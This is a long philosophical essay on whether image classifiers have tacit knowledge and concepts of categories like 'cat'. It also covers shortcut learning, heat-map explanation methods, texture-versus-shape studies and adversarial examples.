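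For causal systematicity she relies on experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the activity inside the model until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought the answer back. Certain modules in the middle layers mattered most. The team then changed weights in such a module so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This also changed most of its answers to reworded questions about the tower but few of its answers about other things, which is the pattern a common factor would produce.

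Budding calls the evidence preliminary, partly because neither result was perfect. She also cites a 2023 finding by Peter Hase and colleagues that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits in the places Meng's method picked out. This weakens the argument somewhat more than she allows, because an edit anywhere along the way can override an answer without changing the information behind it. The fact that edits also changed the answers to reworded questions is better evidence, since it suggests that the different wordings pass through some common stage.

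### Whether the argument carries over to an image classifier

A language model's inputs and outputs are easy to describe semantically, because words conventionally refer to things. The classifier's inputs can be described this way too, since a photograph shows a particular cat if light from that cat reached the camera. Its output is only a position in a list, and it is disputed what makes that position represent cats. If a reliable correlation with cats is enough, the output can also be described semantically, and the classifier meets the condition.

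Syntactic structure is much harder to carry over to image classifiers. Most sentences about the Eiffel Tower contain the words "Eiffel Tower", and a language model looks up the same starting numbers for a word every time it occurs. The edit that made the model place the tower in Rome was attached to the tower's name. Pictures with pointy ears share nothing comparable. The ears may differ in color, distance and position, so no set of pixels has the same values in every picture.

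The design of many image networks supplies the missing common factor for differences in position. In a convolutional network, an early layer applies one small set of weights at every position in the picture. The same weights respond to a pointed outline in the left or right corner, and changing them changes the response everywhere. The network still has to learn to treat ears of different colours, sizes and angles alike.

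Later layers do bring pictures together. With two categories, the answer depends on whether a weighted sum of the last features is above or below a threshold, so all the pictures the network labels "cat" lie on one side of a flat boundary. But a network that had memorized its training pictures one by one would also have its cat pictures on one side. Grouping at the last layer is the outcome of the sorting, whereas Davies wanted a property that guides the processing. Applying Budding's relaxed condition to a classifier therefore requires looking in the middle layers for a point where pictures with pointy ears come together before the network classifies them as cats.

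Uninteresting causal systematicity is also easy to find. The final weights for the "cat" position contribute to every "cat" answer, so damaging them can spoil all those answers. That is true of any classifier of this design and has nothing to do with ears. To test the ears rule, an experimenter needs to find a component that responds to pointy ears on both tabbies and Siamese cats, in profile and head-on. Switching it off should lower the cat score for all of these pictures but make little difference for a cat whose head is behind a curtain. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units should have a smaller effect. Otherwise, the result shows only that damage impairs the network. If one component handles profiles and another handles head-on views, the network has tacit knowledge of two narrower rules.

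Budding's argument thus tells researchers what to look for in a classifier, but her evidence comes from a language model and doesn't show that they will find it. (The methods for finding and naming such components have difficulties of their own.)

### Bodies and shared practices

Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who popularized the term "tacit knowledge", meant more by it than Davies did. He was interested in skills that people have but can't put into words, such as balancing on a bicycle or recognizing a face. Someone who recognizes a friend relies on many details of the face without attending to them, because she is attending to the friend. Thalmann argues that a neural network has no such knowledge, because training combines its features by mathematical optimization, the network doesn't mean anything by the result, and it has no body through which to act or come to harm. He adds that a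 network's workings don't become tacit knowledge merely because nobody can read them. Davies could agree, since a network that has memorized every picture is just as hard to read.

The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes knowledge that people could spell out but haven't, knowledge that depends on the body, and knowledge that belongs to a society. People acquire the social kind only by taking part in a practice. Thalmann holds that further training on selected data doesn't count as taking part, because the network isn't accountable to anyone for what it does.

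The demand for a body is hard to justify for this task. Cycling needs a body because it consists partly in balancing one, but a man paralysed from the neck down since birth can tell cats from dogs in photographs as well as anyone. Collins's demand is easier to justify, because people settle together whether a lion or a cartoon cat counts as a cat, and sometimes they change their minds. If an animal shelter decides to list its wildcat hybrids with the wild animals, the staff hear about it, perhaps argue, and then sort differently. The classifier keeps giving the old answer until someone retrains it on relabelled photographs.

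## Having the concept of a cat

The shelter's staff can change where they list wildcat hybrids because they can think about cats without sorting any. They can wonder whether a hybrid would be safe in a family home, or remember that the last one bit a volunteer. Most philosophical tests for having a concept are meant to detect this ability. The cat-and-dog network fails nearly all of them. Engineers could repair some of the failures fairly easily, which raises the question of what the repairs would achieve.

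### Combining "cat" with other things

The best-known test for having a concept is the generality constraint, which Gareth Evans set out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If a woman can think that the tabby is a cat, and knows what it is for something to be asleep, she must be able to think that the tabby is asleep. If she can also think about a spaniel, she must be able to think that the spaniel is a cat, even though that thought is false.

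The cat-and-dog network has nothing to combine "cat" with. Suppose engineers add a second pair of outputs, "asleep" and "awake", which draw on the same features, so that the program can display four combinations. If it labels sleeping dogs correctly even though its training pictures included none, something inside it responds to sleep in the same way in both animals. That would be a real, though small, achievement. But Evans was writing about thoughts, and the program only displays two words next to each other.

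The philosopher Elisabeth Camp looks for combinations that explain behaviour. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, retells her example of a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat. Plausibly, the dog represents the two other animals separately from the two roles and can pair them in different ways. Camp finds this kind of recombination both in philosophical accounts that tie concepts to language and in psychological accounts on which many animals have concepts. The network with four outputs gives no such evidence, because nothing it does depends on combining "asleep" with "cat".

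Camp also requires that a thinker be able to use a concept when nothing in view prompts it. Many animals can do this, since they can represent what is at a distant place and get there by a new route. A woman in a supermarket can remember that she has run out of cat food, but the classifier computes a cat score only when someone gives it an image. The household robot that leaves the kitchen door open because it has registered that the cat is out would come closer than the classifier to meeting the requirement.

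### Alex the parrot

Alex, a real parrot that Irene Pepperberg studied, did much more than Brandom's imaginary one. As Boge describes the tests, Pepperberg asked Alex whether things were the same or different in a particular respect, such as colour, shape, number or type of object. Some of the objects and colours were new to him. A fixed response to red wouldn't have been enough, since two objects can both be red but differ in shape.

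In 2007 Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels used Alex's success to set a minimum for having a concept. To have the concept of red, an animal needs a concept of some contrasting colour and concepts of at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as round and square. It must be able to combine either colour with either shape, but not the two colours or the two shapes with each other. Newen and Bartels call this a minimal semantic net. They also require more abstraction than grouping things by a visible feature, such as calling anything with a beak a bird. An animal or machine meets their standard if crediting it with these abilities is the most fruitful way to explain its behaviour.

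The cat-and-dog network has one contrasting pair. Outputs for "young" and "adult" would add another, and a separate softmax for each pair would keep "cat" from combining with "dog". That would nominally give the program a net of the required size, but it still couldn't report that a kitten and a puppy are the same in age and different in kind. A programmer could add code that compares the outputs and prints "same age", but the best explanation of that success would be that the programmer wrote the comparison. A network that learned to answer such questions about unfamiliar pairs would have a much better claim to having the concept of a cat, and Newen and Bartels wouldn't require it to talk or be conscious.

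### What follows from being a cat

A concept also supports inferences, and people keep adding to them. A woman who reads that lilies are poisonous to cats moves the vase off the table and warns her neighbour, who has a kitten. She doesn't need a thousand examples to learn this, and her ability to recognize cats doesn't change. In 1993 the philosopher Andy Clark made something like this a condition for concepts in machines. He thought a system must be able to adapt its way of solving problems to a new kind of problem, as well as apply old knowledge to new cases.

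Boge calls the ability of a concept to gain new connections its plasticity. He borrows an example from Gadi Singer of Intel Labs, about biology students who start a course on epigenetics knowing only that the word sounds like "genetics". By the end they connect it with prions, diabetes and antibiotics. The cat-and-dog network cannot take in the fact about lilies. Boge attributes this to its training rather than its limited number of connections, since brains are finite too. Training serves a single goal, here a lower penalty for wrong labels, whereas a person can practise arithmetic by doing sums and then music by playing the guitar.

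Engineers often adapt a trained network to a different task by keeping its features and replacing its last layer, including the "cat" output, with a newly trained one. The same features then serve both tasks. So if a network has anything like reusable concepts, its features are the place to look for them.

### Eighteen invented names

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) took their standard for having a concept from Jerry Fodor, who held that people think in an inner language whose words are concepts. According to Fodor (1998), concepts apply to things in the world, different people can share them, they are parts of thoughts and of other concepts, and they act as causes in the mind. He also held that people learn many of their concepts. Lovering and Pavlick didn't test for learning because hardly anyone doubts that networks learn.

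Their pictures showed simple shapes in 18 classes, with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and a clean or fuzzy outline. A dax, for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean outlines. There were 1,000 training pictures of each class. Three of the five networks had already trained on other images, one on ImageNet and two as parts of CLIP. The other two started from random weights. After 150 volunteers saw three examples of each class, their majority answer matched the intended name only 63 per cent of the time, mainly because fuzzy outlines were hard to see. Random guessing would be right 5.6 per cent of the time.

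The experimenters tested whether the networks named pictures by the right visible properties, using sets of pictures that differed in only one property. The networks named about 98 per cent correctly. In a harder version, each class had its own colour in 99 per cent of the training pictures. The pretrained networks still named about 75 per cent correctly when the colours no longer matched the classes.

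They also asked whether a network represents "horizontal" the same way for ovals as for rectangles. They trained a simple detector to read the layout from the network's features for some classes, then tested it on classes it had not encountered. It did well after varied training, and got about 75 per cent right after training on a single group of classes, which is still well above chance. They then used a mathematical operation to remove the layout information from the features. Detectors could no longer find the layout but could usually still find the shape and the outline, so these parts are at least roughly separable.

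The last test was whether the networks use these parts to name what they see. If a network names a dax partly because it has represented "horizontal", then removing that representation should make it confuse daxes with their vertical counterparts. It didn't, and all five networks still got the layout right far more often than chance.

Lovering and Pavlick count this as a failure but reasonably leave the question of causality open. Their operation removes only information that a flat boundary can separate, and they report results after one round of it, so the layout may have survived elsewhere in the features. Further rounds damaged everything at once. A network may also represent the whole combination separately from its parts and name the picture from that. Their analysis of the layers gave mixed evidence on whether networks build names from parts. The parts became detectable before the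 names did, as expected if they do, but on individual pictures the detectors and the naming mostly made different mistakes until the final layer.

Davies's account of tacit knowledge exposes the same gap, since a structure that an experimenter can detect may not cause the answers. How much this matters for cats depends on how one reads Fodor. Lovering and Pavlick introduce their project by saying that the concept of a cat is related to those of ears and whiskers. Fodor thought that most everyday concepts, including this one, have no parts, so he wouldn't have minded if a network's "cat" didn't depend on its "whiskers". But he would have objected if its "grey cat" didn't depend on its "cat", and the relation between those two is the better comparison for a dax.

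### Locke's triangle

A network that falls short of Fodor's standard might still have something general inside it. Buckner argues in *Empiricism without Magic* that convolutional networks perform a kind of abstraction that empiricist philosophers described but couldn't explain. In 1690 John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle is not equilateral or scalene but "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley mocked this because nobody can picture such a triangle. He and David Hume thought that people reason about a particular triangle and let it stand for the rest. They still had to explain how the mind finds a suitable example, an ability Hume attributed to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

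Buckner's answer is that the general idea is a region in a space where distance measures how differently the system represents two things. At first, a cat seen from the front may lie nearer to a dog seen from the front than to a cat seen from behind. Each layer of the network changes the distances, until the cats lie together. After a convolutional layer has responded to a feature, an operation called pooling passes on only the strongest of several neighbouring responses. If four neighbouring positions respond to the tip of an ear with 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, pooling passes on 0.9. It would still pass on 0.9 if the ear moved slightly and the second and third responses swapped. After many such steps, position and viewing angle matter much less. A region for triangles formed this way includes both equilateral and scalene triangles without being a picture of either.

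Buckner claims only that this gives a network "subjective category representations", not concepts in the logician Gottlob Frege's sense, which would require agreement between thinkers and objective standards of correctness. Critics point out that alterations invisible to people can change a network's answer. Buckner replies that he wants to explain what networks share with the visual systems of mammals in natural conditions. An explanation that broad needn't predict every human judgement.

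Another objection, which Edmund Husserl raised against the empiricists in his *Logical Investigations* (1900–01), predates neural networks. Fodor later argued along similar lines. A ginger cat is similar to both a ginger dog and a black cat. To form the general idea of a cat, the mind has to group the ginger cat with the black one, so it needs the respect in which those two are alike. If it can pick out that respect only by a further similarity, it needs another similarity to pick out that one, and so on without end. Fodor adds that calling contents similar already presupposes that some contents are identical. On this view, layers that group patterns, and then patterns of patterns, never arrive at a concept. They also can't give "cat" exactly the same content each time it is used, which is necessary for "Every cat is an animal, and this is a cat, so this is an animal" to be a good argument.

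The regress would defeat a system that relied only on similarity, but a trained classifier also relies on labels that people chose. It doesn't have to identify the respect in which two cats are alike, because people marked both pictures with the same position in the list, and training strengthened whatever features separated that position from the other one. The position is identical each time, not just similar, so the regress stops at a decision that people made. Husserl's point about logic still holds, because a position in a list can't appear in "every cat" or "no cat" either.

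### Beds that nobody labelled

If people's labels supply the sameness, it would be interesting to find a grouping that nobody labelled. López-Rubio, in *Throwing light on black boxes*, draws on experiments with networks that learned to classify scenes, such as cafeterias and conference rooms. No label mentioned any object in the pictures. Even so, some single units in the trained networks came to respond to beds, cars or trees. He concludes that many visual categories are universal rather than arbitrary, and that a system can pick them up without language. (His visual categories are classes of images, so the category of doors contains pictures of doors and no actual doors.)

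On his account, a unit for cafeterias doesn't count as a discovery, because people supplied the label "cafeteria". By the same rule, a cat unit wouldn't count as a discovery in the cat-and-dog network, but it would be a good example of one in a network that tells living rooms from offices.

López-Rubio takes seriously the worry that researchers are deceiving themselves, since people decide what each unit responds to. He answers that training involved no information about objects, and that the judges who interpreted the units worked separately and largely agreed. He also considers whether a category might be spread over the whole network, with no particular units responsible for it. He cites as counterevidence a network that generates pictures of conference rooms, in which about 20 of the 512 units in one layer account for the curtains. Switching them off one by one gradually removes curtains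 and leaves the other objects alone.

The word "universal" is harder to defend. López-Rubio reports that the same network design develops a category of tables when it trains on kitchens and a category of beds when it trains on bedrooms. He takes this as evidence that people didn't put the categories in. It is equally good evidence that the choice of task determines which categories appear, and a bed is a useful clue to a bedroom only because people furnish houses that way. It is still surprising that training on one set of labels can produce groupings that aren't among those labels. López-Rubio claims no more than that about concepts, following Buckner's modest notion, and says that only a human can connect a visual category with a concept.

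### Stand-ins for concepts

Boge accepts the experiments but thinks "concept" is the wrong word for what they reveal. By a concept he means a fairly stable but revisable mental representation, posited to explain what its owner can do. He says networks have functional concept proxies instead. A structure is a functional concept proxy relative to a set of tasks if it plays the same causal roles as a concept would in every one of those tasks, but not in some task outside the set. The structure behind the cat score could be a proxy for the concept of a cat for sorting ordinary photographs, but it has no role in working out whether a china cat needs feeding.

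The definition is easy to meet. When a referee asked whether an automatic door with an electric eye has a proxy for the concept of a person, Boge answered that it presumably does, because engineers built it that way. He thinks deep networks are special because they develop proxies by themselves. In one study, a network learned to recognize simulated particle collisions that involved a new particle. When the researchers removed information about the particle's mass from the data, the network did no better than guessing. It had learned to depend on mass without having a concept of a particle or its decay.

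Boge gives two reasons for not saying that networks have concepts. First, there is little evidence that networks are conscious, while some human reasoning seems to rely on conscious images, as when someone pictures a triangle changing shape and sees that its angles must keep the same sum. Second, and more important to him, networks lack the connections that a concept should have and contain some that it shouldn't. His example is a network that generated pictures of bedrooms. Some of its units produced greyish-violet smudges, and the pictures improved when researchers switched those units off. No person would learn to associate beds with smudges, so Boge infers that the network had learned only which patterns of pixels go together.

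Boge finds it contrived to reply that the network has a concept of a greyish-violet smudge, or other concepts that are alien to us. If a police officer failed to recognize a wanted man because of a little make-up, nobody would attribute the failure to alien concepts. Since correlations between pixels explain the network's behaviour just as well, Boge sees no reason to posit a concept.

The smudges are weaker evidence than Boge supposes. They may come from a fault in how the network draws, and a child who always draws wobbly beds doesn't think that beds wobble. His point about missing connections is stronger, at least for a network with one task, because it doesn't depend on interpreting a mistake. He presents his view as advice to be cautious, and allows that talk of concepts will become easier to defend as networks take in several kinds of input.

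### Skiing crabs

In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) starts with how people think things through. He asks readers to imagine a crab on skis in a graduation gown. They have never seen one, but they can work out what it might be doing with its claws and whether the gown is flapping. For Shea, a concept is a part of a thought that people can combine freely with other parts. It also gives access to information stored in many of the mind's specialized systems, including those for sight, movement, places and feelings. A man who wonders whether the cat could jump onto the wardrobe may draw on his sense of how cats move, the wardrobe's height and how annoyed he would be if the cat broke the vase on top. The classifier has only one specialized system, and its "cat" label doesn't connect that system with anything else.

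One could object that this describes human thinking at its best rather than what every concept must be. Sarah Fisher, commenting on the book, raised this question about language models, which lack many of the specialized systems that people have. Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, replies that "concept" is a theoretical term that can have several definitions. A demanding definition would require working memory, control of attention and access to rich stores of information. A narrow one would require only general-purpose combination, and would include young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals. But a creature with concepts in the narrow sense might lack most of the power of human thought. Shea would rather list the abilities and say what each explains than argue about which definition is right.

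His approach also avoids a danger that Boge's referees pointed out, that a rich enough notion of a concept would exclude networks before anyone looked at one. The cat-and-dog network still has very little claim to the concept of a cat, because even the narrow definition requires something for "cat" to combine with.

### Facts about networks and standards for the word

Buckner and Boge would make the same predictions about the cat-and-dog network. They would expect it to give the same answer for a cat in profile and a cat seen from the front, but not to use the fact that kittens grow up. They disagree about how many of a concept's functions a structure must perform to count as a concept, and no further experiment on this network would settle that. Frege's demand for objective standards and Husserl's demand for a place in logic are also claims about what a concept is.

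Other disagreements are over factual questions about the networks themselves. One is whether the structure that a detector identifies as "horizontal" helps cause the answer "dax". Lovering and Pavlick expected that newer ways of removing information might change their result. Another is whether the bedroom network's smudges belong with its beds or come from a fault in drawing. Boge's case would be weaker if they came from a fault. A third is whether a network with outputs for "asleep" and "awake" can handle its first sleeping dog. If it could, it would go some way towards passing Evans's test.

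People usually have a reason for asking whether a program has the concept of a cat, though, and the right standard depends on that reason. A woman who wants her holiday photographs sorted needs a program that recognizes cats from any angle, so she should ask whether it is capable of Buckner's kind of abstraction. If she wants a machine to look after her cat while she is away, she should ask whether it can infer that the lilies on the table could poison the cat.

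## Which features the classifier relies on

An image classifier that labels photographs correctly may be relying on the background. If the cats in its training photographs are always on a sofa and the dogs are always on a lawn, the sofa predicts "cat" as well as whiskers do, and training strengthens any feature that helps reduce the classifier's errors. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but doesn't make something a member of the category.

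Engineers test a classifier on photographs it did not train on, but this rarely exposes a shortcut, such as relying on a sofa that appears in the pictures, because the test photographs usually come from the same collection and show the same sofa. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares classifiers that rely on shortcuts to Clever Hans, a horse that became famous around 1900 because he could supposedly count. Hans was reacting to slight clues from his trainer, so he did well as long as the clues were there.

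When a cat-shaped cushion raised the cat score for a sleeping tabby, the right answer didn't look like knowledge because the cushion was there by coincidence. It's less obvious what is wrong with relying on a sofa that appears with cats in every photograph, since that link is not a coincidence. But someone first has to find out that the classifier relies on the sofa, usually with a heat map.

### Two ways to make a heat map

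A heat map marks the parts of a picture that most affected a classifier's answer. One common method uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when each input number changes slightly. A colour photograph has three such numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe how to combine the three rates into a single brightness:

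$$h_i = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial r_i}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial g_i}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial b_i}\right)^2}$$

Here $s$ is the cat score, $r_i$, $g_i$ and $b_i$ are the colour values of pixel $i$, and $h_i$ is that pixel's brightness in the heat map. If the rates are 0.3 for red, −0.4 for green and 0 for blue, $h_i$ is 0.5. Squaring removes the minus signs, so the map doesn't show whether more green would raise the cat score or lower it.

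A gradient map shows where a small change to the image would affect the score most, which isn't always where the score came from. Lapuschkin and colleagues made such maps for a network that plays Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The maps were brighter around the ball than on it, because they marked the places where a ball would have changed the output most. The team prefers layer-wise relevance propagation, a method several of them had helped invent. It divides the output score among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share in the same way, layer by layer, until the whole score is divided among the pixels.

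Both methods require access to the inside of the classifier. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs only its answers. The software divides the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It greys out a random selection of patches, records the classifier's score for the damaged picture, and repeats this many times with other selections. It then looks for the simple formula that best predicts the scores:

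$$g(z) = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_d z_d$$

Each $z$ is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if it is grey, and $d$ is the number of patches. Pictures closer to the original count for more in the fitting. If hiding the cat's head lowers the score by about 0.5 whatever else is hidden, the head gets a weight of about 0.5, while a curtain that doesn't affect the score gets a weight near zero. The user sees the patches with the largest weights.

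Ribeiro and colleagues examined which patches of a photograph led Inception, a Google network, to its labels. The network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 32 per cent, "acoustic guitar" 24 per cent and "Labrador" 21 per cent. The guitar was acoustic. The patches that led to the wrong label included the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake was understandable.

### Wolves in the snow

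The same paper contains the best-known example of a shortcut, which the researchers created on purpose. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a simple classifier on features from an early layer of Inception. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

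The experimenters then showed ten photographs with the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right. In the other two, the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, only three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

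The experiment had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing any explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. A rise from 12 to 25 is still large for such a small group. The experiment measured whether heat maps help people find a shortcut. Freiesleben, like many others, cites it as an example of what neural networks may learn, but it is weak evidence for that because the experimenters chose the photographs to produce the fault.

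Ribeiro and colleagues also describe an unplanned shortcut in a classifier that sorts messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". The word "Posting", which comes from the message headers, appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier was right on 94.0 per cent of the test messages from the same collection, while a second version, trained with many such words removed, was right on 88.6 per cent. On web pages from elsewhere, the first version was right on 57.3 per cent and the second on 69.0 per cent, so choosing between them by test score would have meant choosing the version that did worse on those pages.

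### The tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues found an unplanned shortcut in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 categories. Researchers had used the collection for years to compare classifiers, but apparently nobody had noticed that about one fifth of its horse photographs have a source tag, a line of text that gives the picture's source, at the bottom or bottom left.

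The classifier that used the tag was an older type of system, not a neural network. It summarized the statistics of many small image patches using Fisher vectors, then passed them to a simple linear classifier. Its heat maps for horses were brightest in the lower left corner. The team checked this by editing the photographs. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the classifier no longer labeled it "horse", and when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it did.

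Removing the tag hardly affected the answer of a neural network that had first trained on ImageNet, and the network's heat maps were brightest on the horse and rider. Yet the older classifier scored almost as well on horses. Its average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the real horse photographs above the others, was 80.45 per cent, compared with 81.60 for the network. For cats, the older classifier scored 59.92 and the network 81.10. Someone who had only these numbers might conclude that the older classifier was poor at cats but had mastered horses.

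Because nobody can closely inspect thousands of heat maps, the team also wrote software that groups similar ones. The software found four strategies that the older classifier used to label pictures "horse". One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping, and two on the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

The same software showed that the neural network was using strips added to the edges of photographs as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepts only square pictures, so the engineers had filled out the others by repeating the pixels at their edges. In photographs of aeroplanes, this mostly produced plain blue strips. The team had missed the network's reliance on them when inspecting the heat maps one by one.

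### Knowing a horse by its tag

Suppose the older classifier answers "horse" for a tagged photograph of a horse. The answer is correct, and in this collection the tag is a good sign of a horse. It may seem obvious that the classifier doesn't know there is a horse in the picture, because it relied on the tag rather than the animal.

But people know many things from features that aren't part of the object itself. A picture editor who has learned that a certain agency photographs only horses can know that a print shows a horse by seeing only the agency's name in the corner. Someone who sees a colleague's coat on its hook may know that the colleague is in. So if the classifier's answer isn't knowledge, the reason can't be that the tag isn't part of the horse.

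Goldman's condition on perceptual knowledge explains this better. It requires that there be no relevant situations in which the same appearance would lead to a false answer. Within the collection there are few or none, since the tag appears on horse photographs. There are many on the internet, where any agency may put its name on a picture of a car. A reliabilist who is willing to call the classifier's answer a belief can therefore say that it is knowledge inside the collection but correct only by luck outside it. This is a little uncomfortable, because the weights and the picture may be the same in both places, but the editor would be in the same position if she moved to a magazine where the agency's name appeared on photographs of everything.

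The editor does have two advantages over the classifier. She will stop relying on the agency's name if she hears that it has started photographing cars, and she can lift her hand and look at what it covers. The classifier fails when the tag is missing, which is strong evidence against its knowing how to recognize horses. A shortcut therefore undermines a claim of know-how more than a claim that the classifier knows what a particular picture shows.

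Many cases are less clear than the tag. The older classifier recognized boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Water isn't part of a boat either, but boats are usually on water for a good reason, and a person who sees a distant speck on a lake uses the same clue. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* points out that a sailing boat may also sit on a trailer. Water might be a good clue for a harbour camera, though it wouldn't help to tell a boat from a buoy.

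### Fur and outlines

Fur is part of a cat, so a classifier that relied on fur would not be using a shortcut like the tag. It might still recognize cats very differently from the way people do. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues used software that transfers the texture of one picture to the shapes in another to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly went by shape and answered "cat", whereas convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified the images by texture, as "elephant". Many researchers concluded that such networks have a bias towards texture.

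Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the transferred textures also carried colours and bits of outline, and that there was more texture than shape in the images because the texture covered the background as well as the object. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues also distinguish preferring a feature from needing it, since a classifier that favours texture when both texture and shape are available may still work well with shape when texture is removed.

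The team removed one kind of feature at a time to find out which ones classifiers need. They used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. Smoothing reduced the texture while keeping the main edges. Cutting a picture into nine squares and shuffling them destroyed its overall shape, and doing the same with 36 squares also destroyed the shapes of its parts. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose its category from an alphabetical list of names.

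ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, kept 80 per cent of its usual accuracy when the images were smoothed, and 83 per cent when they were cut into nine squares and the squares were shuffled. With 36 squares it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent. On this test the network depended much more than people did on the shapes of parts, such as an ear or a paw.

The figures of 80 and 28 per cent aren't directly comparable, because by the team's measures the smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. A filter that removed more texture might have done more harm. The comparison with people is stronger, because they saw the same shuffled pictures and could still name most of the objects.

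Better training made a large difference. The same ResNet50 design, trained with a modern recipe, kept 62 per cent of its accuracy with 36 squares, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65 per cent. Some other networks with up-to-date training still depended heavily on the shapes of parts. Vision-language models such as CLIP came closest to people.

The features a classifier relies on also depend on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. It would therefore be a mistake to say that neural networks in general rely on texture, or on shape. An engineer who wants to know which features a particular cat-and-dog network needs has to test that network.

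### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an image with a slight change that people often can't see but that makes a classifier give the wrong label. Boge discusses a famous case in which a network correctly labelled a photograph as a panda. After researchers added a faint pattern that looks like random noise, the network labelled it a gibbon, with even higher confidence.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose each is a whole number from 0 to 255, and an attacker changes every one by 1 in whichever direction favours "dog". Each change might reduce the cat score's lead over the dog score by only 0.00005 on average, but if the effects simply add up, the total reduction is about 7.5. The cat score for the tabby on the windowsill, which was 3.0 points ahead, is now 4.5 points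 behind, and softmax gives "dog" about 99 per cent. The attacker can find the right direction for every number from the gradient, which gradient heat maps also use.

A classifier trained on altered images with their correct labels copes with alterations of that type, but Boge reports that it will probably still fail on images altered by a different method. In one study he cites, simulated snow or fog caused serious mistakes, but heavier snow was not generally more likely to cause them, even though it hid more of the object. He infers that the network was relying on the distribution of pixel values rather than on anything a person would recognize as a feature of the object.

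People can make sense of some of these mistakes. Boge mentions 2019 experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people could predict the wrong labels that a network would probably give to adversarial images. Buckner adds that a network must choose a label from its list, so its output can't show that an image looks like a panda with something odd about it. Boge replies that the experiments used only a selection of adversarial images, on which networks and people still partly agree.

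An experiment that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019 suggests that the invisible patterns may be useful. They slightly altered each photograph in an ordinary labelled collection until an existing classifier gave it a particular wrong label, then replaced the correct label with that wrong one. A picture that anyone would call a cat might now be labelled "dog". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. The network did far better than chance, though not as well as a normally trained one.

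This is surprising because, in one version of the experiment, each category always received the same wrong label. If cats were always labeled "dog", a network that relied on visible shapes would have learned to call cats dogs. The new network could have learned to recognize real dogs only from the slight alterations to the images, so those alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of dogs. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features because they help to predict the label but a small change can erase them.

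How often people alter pictures in this way matters to whether the classifier has knowledge. An attack on someone's holiday album is a remote possibility, which Goldman wouldn't count against the classifier. The possibility isn't remote for a camera at a border crossing, where people have a motive to mislead it. Boge notes that networks can also fail on unaltered photographs of objects in strange positions or against unusual backgrounds.

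### What a heat map leaves out

A heat map shows where something in the picture affected the score, but not what it was. If the brightest patch covers the tabby's head, the classifier may be relying on the ears, the fur, its colour, or a faint pattern that nobody can see. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro". LIME can't explain this by highlighting patches, because the sepia tone covers the whole picture. The same limit applies to an adversarial alteration that covers the whole picture.

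Some heat maps may have little to do with what the classifier learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. They made new heat maps after each step. Random weights destroy the network's ability to sort pictures, so a map that explains how the trained network sorts them should change. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, changed very little and still traced the outlines of the object. A simple edge detector, which has no training, draws similar outlines.

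Alexander Binder and colleagues, several of whom had worked on relevance propagation, replied in 2023 that the test is partly unfair. When only the later layers have random weights, the early layers still respond strongly to the same parts of the picture, and these strong responses are likely to have a large effect on the output whatever the later weights are. Even a faithful map should therefore still partly resemble the original. This is a reasonable defence of methods whose maps change somewhat, but not of those whose maps stay the same after the early layers are randomised too.

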